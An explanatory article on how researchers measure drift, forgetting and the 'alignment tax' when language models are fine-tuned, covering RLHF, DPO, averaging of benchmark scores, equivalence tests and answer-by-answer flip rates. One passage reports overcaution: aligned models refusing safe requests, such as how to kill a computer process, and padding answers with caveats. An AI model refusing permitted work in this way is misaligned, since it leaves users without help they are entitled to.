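# Measuring drift and capability loss after fine-tuning on a narrow objective

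## What is compared when a model is fine-tuned on one goal

Fine-tuning trains a language model towards one goal, such as answers that human raters like, correct arithmetic, or code in a particular style, after pretraining on a very large body of text has given it broad abilities. Fine-tuning usually changes the same weights (the model's adjustable numbers, often billions of them) that the model uses for everything else, so a model tuned to please raters may also translate or summarise differently afterwards. Researchers study this side effect by comparing the tuned model with the starting model, which is the model as it was before that fine-tuning. Many papers call the starting model the base or reference model.

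### Output distributions and benchmark scores

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. For example, after the list 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 63, a language model puts a very high probability on 64 (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*).

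Since every step has a probability, so does a whole answer. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, therefore treat a model as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over all possible answers. Write P(y | x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x, and yₜ for the answer's token number t. Then

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

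An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The text a user sees is one sample from the model's distribution over possible answers or, under greedy decoding, the result of taking the most probable token at every step.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the share marked correct. Marking rules vary between benchmarks. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe for fine-tuning, mark grade-school maths problems by checking whether the last number in the model's response is the right answer. For programming tasks, they draw several samples, run the code, and count a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes the tests. On MMLU, an exam-style test with many subjects, they average within each subject and then across subjects, so a question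 in a small subject counts for more than one in a large subject. Their models often ignored the answer format requested in one set of competition maths problems, so their scoring program looks for the answer in three ways. A stricter program could have given the same weights a lower score. Because a benchmark score depends on the prompt format, decoding rule and marking rule as well as the model, a fair comparison between models has to keep those three the same.

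### Four ways of tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. At each position in an answer, training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the example. The examples come from a source other than the model, and the plain objective has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. When the examples are instructions with answers, researchers also call this instruction fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was done for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and GPT-3 was trained on a set of about 13,000 prompts.

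Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives an answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). The difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a person would prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This is called on-policy training because the model is trained on answers it has just produced.

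RLHF also carries a penalty for leaving the starting model. With P for the model in training and P₀ for the starting model, the algorithm maximises the average, over the model's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β · log [ P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write down the distribution that solves this problem exactly: each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. With β at 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7; with β at 0.1, by about 22,000. They justify the penalty on two grounds. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a penalty the language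 model may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Neither ground concerns ability on other tasks, and the formula averages over the tuning prompts only, so it puts no direct limit on what happens to a prompt of another kind.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It needs a fixed collection of prompts, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and it trains on the reward margin

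m = log [ P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x) ] − log [ P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x) ]

The loss for each pair is −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the margin m grows, and the pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most influence on the weight updates. The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, not on how probable each one is. Suppose both answers start with probability 0.010. If the preferred one rises to 0.020 and the rejected one falls to 0.005, the margin is log 4. If they instead fall to 0.008 and 0.002, the margin is still log 4 and the loss is the same, even though half of the pair's original probability has moved to other answers.

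DPO in this basic form does not sample answers from the model during training. Lambert and colleagues call preference data "on-policy" when some of the answers in the pairs come from their own SFT model. Those answers represent the model when DPO begins, but less so as its weights change. Strictly on-policy training keeps sampling new answers from the current model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a check. The training program checks whether the model's final answer to a maths problem matches the known solution, or whether its text meets a stated constraint, and gives a reward only if it does. Lambert and colleagues, who named the method, keep RLHF's KL penalty and on-policy sampling. They apply the method last, after SFT and DPO.

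### The same prompts, before and after

Researchers studying drift and capability loss give the same prompts to the starting model and the tuned model and compare their outputs. They do this on the task the tuning targeted, to see whether it worked, and on other tasks, to see what else changed. Kim and colleagues, who tune with DPO, check the target task by counting how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability on held-out preference pairs, and check everything else on benchmarks that do not overlap with the tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues asked people to judge answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, then ran public tests of skills such as reading comprehension and translation.

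The choice of starting model depends on the question. Lambert and colleagues published their model after each training stage, so a reader can start from the SFT model to measure the effect of DPO, or from the pretrained model to measure the effect of the whole sequence. The two comparisons can even show changes in opposite directions. They are easy to confuse in the case of InstructGPT, because the penalty in its training kept the model close to the SFT version, while Ouyang and colleagues measured lost performance against the original GPT-3.

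Using the same prompts for both models also requires care, because a pretrained model continues text and may respond to a bare question with more questions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-3 with a prefix that put it into an instruction-following mode. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares each tuned model with its own starting checkpoint on the same questions, and gives pretrained models a few worked examples solely to teach the answer format. Without a prefix or examples, some of what looks like learning would only be familiarity with the format, but adding them means the two models no longer receive quite the same text. Either choice affects the comparison, so researchers have to report which one they made.

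### Drift, forgetting and alignment tax

Drift is any change in the probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs for the same prompt. It can be good, bad or neutral, and on the tuned task it is the purpose of fine-tuning. Degradation is a change for the worse, which has to be judged against a standard such as a correct answer, a rater's judgment or a list of things the model should do. For example, a tuned model that opens every reply with a greeting has drifted on nearly every prompt without getting worse at algebra.

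A model can also degrade without its score changing. On a question with four options, for example, the starting model might give the correct option a probability of 0.70, while the tuned model gives it 0.40 and each wrong option 0.20. Both models answer correctly under greedy decoding, so the score does not change, but under sampling the accuracy falls from 70% to 40%. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, make the general point that reducing behaviour to a performance figure loses information, since behaviour can change while performance on the task does not.

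The study of forgetting in neural networks goes back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. They taught a small network the sums that add one to a digit, then trained it on the sums that add two, and found that it could no longer do the first set. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the abruptness of the loss surprised researchers, who had expected new learning to erase old learning gradually. In the general sense, forgetting is any loss of a model's earlier abilities through later training on anything, whether or not the loss is catastrophic.

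Sanati and colleagues object that existing definitions of forgetting, as movement of the weights, movement of the output distribution, or decline on earlier tasks, do not isolate lost information. They propose training a learner on outcomes drawn from its own predictions. These outcomes contain nothing new, so the predictions should not change on average, and any shift counts as forgetting. By this definition, an exact Bayesian learner does not forget, even though its parameters change with each observation. The definition is a useful reminder that not every change in a model is a loss. But applying it requires simulating further training steps, which a before-and-after comparison of two finished models does not include, so the plainer definition above remains the practical one for fine-tuning.

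The term "alignment tax" came from a different worry, which Askell and colleagues describe as the concern that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". They call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. One of their tests involved no training and compared results on each task with and without a prompt containing fourteen exemplary conversations. Because the weights stayed the same, any ability lost under the prompt would return when the prompt was removed, so this kind of tax would involve no forgetting. They also headed their discussion "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", which allows for the effect to be negative or positive. Later papers mostly use the term for what preference tuning (RLHF or DPO) does to a model's weights. Ouyang and colleagues use it for drops in performance on public tests after RLHF, and Kim and colleagues call it a form of catastrophic forgetting.

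Forgetting and the alignment tax overlap when a model loses an ability because it was trained to be aligned. If a model is trained further on program code and then does worse on history questions, that is forgetting, but it isn't an alignment tax because nobody was aligning the model. Conversely, an aligned model may refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer because the question resembles a violent one, even though it may well still be able to explain it. The refusal still makes the model less useful, and Lambert and colleagues test for it with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes 250 safe requests worded like unsafe ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts such refusals among the symptoms of the tax, along with stiff, caveat-laden prose.

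The same guide also distinguishes forgetting from the tax by whether the ability is destroyed or only suppressed, but this is too neat to serve as a definition. Harmon and colleagues point out that when a model's answer changes from right to wrong, the model may still hold the knowledge but fail to draw on it, and this can happen after any kind of training. Whether an ability is gone has to be tested in each case and can't be inferred from the name of the training method.

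Researchers compare the tuned model with the starting model in four ways. They subtract the tuned model's average benchmark score from the starting model's. They count the test items that the tuned model newly gets wrong and those it newly gets right. They compute the distance between the two models' output distributions. They also look for changes in behaviour that accuracy doesn't measure, such as refusals or a different style. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models. Researchers also disagree about whether preference tuning reduces ability at all, whether a tuned model's distance from its starting model predicts how much ability it has lost, and whether a lost ability is gone or only harder to elicit.

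## Loss measured as a drop in average scores

The commonest measure of what fine-tuning cost a model is the drop in its average benchmark score. Kim and colleagues write cₖ for a model's score on benchmark k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define for K benchmarks

C(model) = (1/K) Σₖ cₖ(model)

F = C(starting model) − C(tuned model)

They name C the aggregate general capability and F the catastrophic forgetting, which is a dramatic name for a number that often comes to a point or two out of a hundred. A positive F means that the tuned model scores lower on average. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax by the same subtraction:

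tax = Φ(starting model) − Φ(tuned model)

Here Φ is any measure of performance on a general set of tests. If Φ is the mean score, the tax equals F.

The average is easy to compute because it needs only the models' final answers and a program to mark them. A researcher can compute it for a model whose weights are secret, or from scores that someone else published years ago. It also makes large comparisons easier to read. Kim and colleagues tuned two models towards two goals on twelve different selections of preference data, and a single average for each of the 48 resulting models lets a reader rank them. Averaging also reduces random error. If chance shifts each of five scores by about 2 points, it typically shifts their mean by about 0.9.

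The average is also close to the quantity a developer uses to decide whether to release a tuned model. A developer who releases one model to everybody can't accept the tuning for conversation and decline it for algebra, so they have to weigh all the gains and losses together. Kim and colleagues do this explicitly by looking for the training data that maximises R − F, where R is the rise in preference accuracy on held-out pairs and F is the drop in mean benchmark score. This weights a point of preference accuracy the same as a point of mean benchmark score. That weighting is open to dispute, but anyone who releases a tuned model has accepted some weighting. Ouyang and colleagues had another reason to care about the total: if aligning a model makes it less capable, people have an incentive to use more capable but unaligned models.

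### InstructGPT and the papers that followed

Ouyang and colleagues found the drops while training InstructGPT. They compared the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene, and the score is accuracy. SQuAD v2 and DROP contain questions about a passage, and DROP's often require counting or arithmetic. Both are scored by F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU is a similar measure for translations. Each cell below gives the score without worked examples in the prompt, then the score with them.

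| Task | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

Without worked examples, SQuAD fell by almost a third and DROP by more than half. To repair this, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text z:

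RLHF objective + γ · average of log P(z)

They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every model-generated answer, which doubled the training time. Raters liked the resulting model about as much as before. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, and SQuAD recovered completely when the prompt contained examples. Translation recovered about two thirds of its loss, while DROP without examples hardly changed. They had also tried a simpler remedy, strengthening the penalty for diverging from the starting model, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Even at a hundred times the default strength, the penalty did not restore SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward.

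Some of the damage came from supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained with supervised fine-tuning only. It scored 15.8 on DROP without examples in the prompt, so most of that drop came before reinforcement learning. With examples it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3. In translation, most of the loss came with RLHF, with a loss of 2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 15 after RLHF. The split between the two stages is approximate because the RLHF run began from a slightly different supervised model.

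A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They applied RLHF to models of several sizes and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. The small models lost ability, sometimes severely. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it did. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the only benchmark on which the large models did not improve. RLHF even raised the programming scores of models already tuned on code, presumably because it made them generally better at following instructions. These results were consistent with an earlier claim by Askell and colleagues that modest interventions such as prompting do not compromise large models. Bai and colleagues cited evidence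 that larger networks forget less, and warned that studying only small models could be misleading.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the InstructGPT losses grew with size. Without worked examples, SQuAD scores fell by 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion, and DROP followed the same pattern. The two teams also used different benchmarks, with only HellaSwag from Bai and colleagues' seven appearing in Ouyang and colleagues' tests. Five of those seven are multiple choice, while the large InstructGPT losses came on tasks where the model writes its answer and a program counts matching words.

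On those tasks, a change of style can lower the score. For example, the reference answer to a DROP question about the second-largest age group in a city is "25 to 44". The answer "People aged 25 to 44 were second most numerous" is also right, but only three of its nine words match, so its F1 is 0.5. Chattier answers could therefore account for part of the measured loss, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

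The average drop in scores means little without a measure of what the tuning accomplished, because a model that isn't trained at all shows no drop. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, plotted the two against each other. They began with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model that they had tuned on shared chatbot conversations. In each round of preference tuning, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the model trained on those answers. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense question answering rose first and fell later, so whether that skill showed a gain or a loss depended on when training stopped.

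Lin and colleagues then compared remedies. They stopped training early, penalised movement of the weights, trained only small add-on matrices, and penalised changes in the output. Each remedy reduced the forgetting and also gave up some reward. The best trade came from averaging the weights of the starting model, θ₀, and the tuned model, θ:

θ_mix = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

Varying α from 0 to 1 produces a range of models between the two. At nearly every level of reward, these intermediate models kept more of the old abilities than the other methods did. They also beat rehearsal of pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when rehearsal used four times as much text as the tuning data. Lin and colleagues suspect the rehearsal sample was still too small, since it covered about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

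These numbers all come from models that were superseded long ago (GPT-3, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model and OpenLLaMA-3B). The newer papers still measure loss by subtraction, but with different models and benchmarks. Kim and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Meta and Alibaba had already tuned these models on instructions and preferences, so both papers measure the drop after a further round of tuning. Neither paper uses HellaSwag, SQuAD or translation. Kim and colleagues use MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, GSM8K for school maths, HumanEval for programming, and IFEval, which checks whether an answer meets explicit constraints. Their drops range from 0.1 to 5.4 points, depending on the model and the preference data. These models are from 2024 and small by present standards, so the newer figures will become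 outdated too.

### Benchmarks, weights and units

The mean depends first on what goes into it. Over the four tasks in the InstructGPT table, without worked examples, the average drop after RLHF is 13.4 points. Ouyang and colleagues ran the same models on four other language tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether a conclusion follows from a passage, working out which noun a pronoun refers to, and answering questions in a running conversation. Over all eight, the drop is 6.4 points. They had singled out the worst tasks for a good reason, since they were looking for damage to repair, but someone who quotes the four as InstructGPT's alignment tax doubles it. (Both means also mix accuracy, F1 and BLEU, and a BLEU point isn't the same thing as a percentage point of correct answers.)

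Public benchmarks also tend to use tasks that a program can mark. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering made up about 18% of what their customers used the models for, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. An average over exam questions may therefore leave out most of what users would notice.

How an average weights its benchmarks matters as much as which benchmarks it includes. In one run, Kim and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for helpfulness on a small share of the preference data, chosen by a method called NICE. The scores below are theirs, and the question counts are the sizes of the public test sets.

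| Benchmark | Questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 73.49 | 73.86 | +0.37 |
| IFEval | 541 | 76.37 | 72.85 | −3.52 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 89.51 | 89.42 | −0.09 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 84.15 | 79.27 | −4.88 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 84.08 | 87.49 | +3.41 |

The model's average score falls by 0.94 points if each benchmark has equal weight, but rises by 0.40 if each question does. The model solved eight fewer programming problems and 45 more maths questions, but HumanEval has so few problems that the programming loss has more effect on the equal-weight mean. Neither scheme is wrong. Equal weights treat programming as being as important as general knowledge, while counting by question gives MMLU four fifths of the weight. A company that sells a coding assistant might give HumanEval half the weight, and would then report a loss of 2.4 points. The weights reflect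 the developer's priorities, and a developer who chooses them after seeing the scores can get nearly any result.

The last choice is whether to report an absolute drop, which is the difference between the two scores, or a relative drop, which is that difference divided by the starting score. Sun and colleagues summarise their results by averaging relative changes across ten benchmarks, four of safety and six of general ability. On SimpleQA, a hard test of short factual answers, supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 1.90% to 0.72%. This is an absolute drop of 1.2 percentage points and a relative drop of 62%.

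SimpleQA alone can reverse a ranking. Across the six general benchmarks, plain safety tuning lowers the average score by 2.3 points, while a variant that mixes in 10,000 general-purpose answers lowers it by 2.8, so the variant is worse by absolute drop. By average relative change, plain tuning loses 13% and the variant gains 10%, almost entirely because its SimpleQA score rose from 1.90% to 3.54%. Relative changes are still useful, since a fall from 4% to 2% may mean that half of a rare skill has gone. But averaging them gives the most weight to the benchmarks where the model initially scored lowest. Sun and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the aggregate alone.

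### Sampling error and the equivalence test

Chance adds an error of its own. A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score, meaning the typical size of this chance deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two scores from separate samples, the squared errors add:

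SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Suppose a model answers 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 four-choice questions correctly before tuning and 770 after, a drop of 3 points. The formula gives a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.77 × 0.23/1,000), or about 1.84 points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side, from about −6.0 to +0.02 points. The data do not establish a loss, because the interval just includes zero.

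It is tempting to conclude that the tuning preserved the ability. That doesn't follow, because a small enough benchmark will fail to show almost any loss. Someone who wants to claim preservation needs an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the change is small. The researcher fixes a tolerance in advance, say 5 points, and runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One asks whether the data rule out a loss of 5 points or more, and the other asks whether they rule out a gain of 5 points or more. Both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies wholly between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% wide because each test leaves 5% at its own end.)

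In the example, the data easily rule out a large gain but not a large loss, because −5 is only 1.09 standard errors below the observed −3 and the test requires 1.645. So the 1,000 questions show neither a loss nor preservation within 5 points. With about 2,300 questions and the same two percentages, the interval would run from −5 to −1. The data would then show a real loss and be just enough to show that it is within the tolerance. A developer might reasonably act on both findings.

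Developers must choose the tolerance using something other than the data, such as how the model will be used. If a 5-point loss in algebra would make a tutoring product useless, a tolerance of 5 points is too wide, even if the benchmark can't reliably detect smaller losses. A developer who cares only about losses can skip the test for gains.

This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions, although both models answered the same ones. A paired test accounts for the shared questions and usually gives a narrower interval, but it requires each model's answer to each question, and most papers report only totals. The calculation also doesn't correct for lucky guesses among the four options.

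Small benchmarks make the problem acute. The pronoun test in the InstructGPT paper has 104 questions, so the fall from 74.0% to 68.3% after RLHF amounts to six questions, and its standard error is about 6 points. In the NICE run, the HumanEval loss of 4.9 points has a standard error of 4.3 and could easily be chance. The GSM8K gain of 3.4 has one of 1.4 and probably isn't. The equal-weight mean takes in all of this noise. Its standard error is

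SE(mean) = (1/K) · √( Σₖ SEₖ² )

which for the five benchmarks comes to about 1.1 points if each score is treated as a simple share of correct answers. The drop of 0.94 then has a 90% interval from −2.7 to +0.8. That would pass a tolerance of 3 points and fail one of 2. HumanEval, with fewer than 1% of the questions, contributes more than 60% of the variance.

Kim and colleagues use greedy decoding to remove the randomness of sampling answers from their scores. The scores still depend on which questions are on the test and on randomness in training, since a second run that sees the data in a different order ends with somewhat different weights. An interval computed from the questions covers only the one tuned model, and covering the training recipe would take several runs.

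### Gains that cancel losses

Even with enough questions and a sensible tolerance, the mean can hide a loss on one task behind a gain on another. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and after RLHF the share of InstructGPT's answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1% to 75.2%. When that score is averaged with the scores on the eight language tasks, the mean falls only from 55.2 to 55.1, because gains totaling 66 points nearly offset losses totaling 67. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that RLHF had left the model about as able as before, even though its score for reading a passage and answering questions had fallen by 20 points.

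An average can be reported alongside the individual benchmark scores, which Sun and colleagues treat as their main evidence, with the aggregate as a compact summary. A developer can also set a tolerance for each benchmark, so that more truthful answers can't offset worse translation. But individual scores are less stable than the average. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so at a score near 84%, the unpaired interval for the difference between two models extends more than 6 points to either side. The comparison would fail a 5-point tolerance even if the two models scored exactly the same.

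Separate tolerances also don't reveal cancellation within a single benchmark, because each benchmark score is itself a mean over questions. In the 1,000-question example, the model may have lost 30 right answers and gained none, or lost 130 and gained 100. In the second case, about one in six of its formerly right answers is now wrong. Both cases give 800 right answers before fine-tuning and 770 after, with the same unpaired interval. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a record of which questions each model got right.

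## Loss measured answer by answer

With a record of each answer, a researcher can sort a benchmark's questions into four groups. The model was right both before and after tuning, wrong both times, right before and wrong after (a lost answer), or wrong before and right after (a gained answer). Write L for the number of lost answers, G for the number of gained answers and N for the number of questions. The change in accuracy is

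change = (G − L) / N

Harmon and colleagues think that gains in knowledge should not be counted as offsetting losses. If a model forgets one US president and learns about another, the gain doesn't help someone who asks about the first. Nor does it help a programmer who needs the syntax of a cloud service if the model now remembers a rule of NumPy, a library for numerical computing. An average treats a benchmark's questions as interchangeable samples of one task, which may be fair for recognising cats in photographs but not for facts, because each fact is useful in its own right.

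The argument is strongest for questions about facts. It is weaker for column additions of the same length, because they are nearly interchangeable and a developer has little reason to care which ones the model gets right. Most broad benchmarks contain both kinds of question, so how much a lost answer matters depends partly on the question.

Fine-tuning can make a model lose almost as many correct answers as it gains. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 256 medical exam questions and then tested it on four unrelated benchmarks, with 512 questions from each. Averaged over the four benchmarks and two training runs, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so the mean score rose by 0.05 points.

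### The negative flip rate

The practice of counting lost answers came to language models from image classification. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate, L/N, to describe what goes wrong when a company replaces an old model with a better one. They imagined a new version of a photo-management program that makes fewer mistakes overall, but feels like a step backwards each time it mislabels a photo that the old version labelled correctly.

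They also found that flips are common between models of equal quality. Two image networks with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other loses the correct answer on 5.2% of the images. This loss isn't forgetting, because neither network was trained from the other.

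A less accurate model makes more errors that could be negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. That expected rate is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. For two smaller networks, each with about 70% accuracy, it is about 21%. The measured rate was 6.4%, or 30% of that. Separately trained networks therefore make many of the same mistakes, though far from all.

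Xie and colleagues (2021) later tried to reduce such flips by training several models and choosing the most central one, according to *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024). Echterhoff and colleagues then applied the measure to large language models. They replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 and trained each for the same task with small add-on weights. On HellaSwag, accuracy hardly moved, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but the new model lost 10.27% of the answers. Because the underlying pretrained model changed, this figure doesn't estimate the loss from fine-tuning. *MUSCLE* also counts cases in which one wrong answer replaces another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. Counts of lost and gained answers leave those cases out.

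The negative flip rate is a share of all questions. A different measure divides the lost answers by the questions that the model previously got right:

share of previously right answers lost = L / (a · N)

where a is the accuracy before tuning. The two shares can give very different impressions. When Echterhoff and colleagues replaced Phi 1 with Phi 1.5, two small models from Microsoft, accuracy on school maths rose from 3.41% to 30.02%. The new model lost only 2.01% of all questions, but that was 59% of what the old one had got right. Few users would miss those answers, given the improvement. But someone who had built a tool around the old model's few successes would find more than half of them gone.

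Cho and colleagues report the complement of this measure, which they call Retention. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to classify the stance a text takes, using different learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. At one of the higher rates, mean accuracy on four unrelated tasks fell by only 3.0 points, but Retention was 82.2%, meaning the model had lost nearly 18% of its earlier right answers. At the lowest rate, accuracy fell by 0.1 points and Retention was 97.0%.

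The number of lost answers as a share of all questions can be compared directly with the average drop, because the drop is the lost share minus the gained share. The number of lost answers as a share of previously right answers estimates the risk for a user who has been relying on a correct answer.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that guesses at random on a four-choice question will be right a quarter of the time. If it guesses right before tuning and wrong afterwards, the question counts as a lost answer even though the model never knew it. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many such flips occur, using only the accuracy before and after tuning and the number of options, k.

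Their first assumption is that a model either knows the answer or guesses uniformly among the k options. Out of every k guesses, on average one is right and k − 1 are wrong. So for every k − 1 wrong answers there is one lucky one, and the share of questions that the model got right by luck before tuning is

lucky share = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

With 80% accuracy on four-option questions, the model got 20% wrong, so it got 6.7% right by luck and knew the other 73.3%.

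Their second assumption is that guesses before and after tuning are independent. With b for the accuracy after tuning, they multiply the share right by luck before by the share wrong after:

losses expected by chance = (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

They subtract this from L/N, and if the result is negative they set it to zero. The same reasoning for gained answers leads to the same expression, so the correction takes equal amounts off losses and gains. It leaves the change in accuracy alone unless one of the two hits zero. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-choice test and the model gains no answers. The expected chance losses are 0.20 × 0.30 / 3, or 2%, which reduces the loss from 10% to 8%. (The paper's own text gives about 6% for this case, but that doesn't follow from its formula.)

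The same assumptions put a ceiling on how much a model can forget, since it can't lose what it never knew:

largest possible loss = (k · a − 1) / (k − 1)

The most a model can lose is the share of questions it could answer without guessing before tuning. On a four-choice test, this ceiling is 73.3% for a model that starts at 80% accuracy but only 6.7% for one that starts at 30%, so a small loss from 30% is weak evidence of how well the tuning preserved the model's knowledge. For gains, the ceiling is the share of questions the model can answer without guessing after tuning.

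Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and the correction can be too small or too large. For example, a model with 80% accuracy might keep all its knowledge but guess afresh on the 26.7% of questions it doesn't know. It would guess right the first time and wrong the second on 1/4 × 3/4 of those questions, or 5% of the whole test. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, because it uses the chance of a wrong answer on an average question (20%) instead of on a question the model guesses (75%). However, a tuned model may well repeat its starting model's guesses, because it inherits much from that model. If it always did, luck would cause no flips, and subtracting even 1.3% would be too much. The corrected figures are best read as rough adjustments, not as a count of facts the model once knew.

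### Losses by training stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues applied the corrected measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks divided into nearly 100 subjects. The table shows some of their results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Figures are percentages of questions, corrected for guessing and averaged over subject groups.

| Further training | Resulting model | Lost | Gained | Largest possible loss |
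|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9 | 6.3 | 60.4 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 | 58.6 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
| Reasoning, starting from a pretrained model | R1-Distill-Qwen | 8.7 | 14.3 | 50.1 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 62.1 |
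| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 62.1 |
| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Reasoning, large maths dataset | OpenMath2 | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 |

"Reasoning" here means using supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to train a model to write out long chains of working before it answers. Harmon and colleagues did not separate the two methods, because they found similar patterns of loss and gain with both.

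Several of these models improved on average but got a substantial number of questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Instruction tuning corrected more of Qwen2.5's answers than it made wrong, but 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong. Among the models trained on large reasoning datasets, the worst losses followed training on code or maths alone, and the broader OpenThinker3 mixture did less damage. Harmon and colleagues are cautious about this group and found no single factor that explained its results. They found much less forgetting in these widely used models than they had expected from earlier research, which often trains a model on one task after another.

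The gains were largest in mathematics, at 19% after instruction tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 34% for R1-Distill-Qwen. Losses after instruction tuning were often highest in the groups labelled Culture and Knowledge, where Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% and 20.6%. But Culture consists of only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and Knowledge includes counting objects and a reading test alongside general facts. A large loss in either group is a reason to look at the individual tasks, but it isn't evidence that a model has lost its knowledge of a culture.

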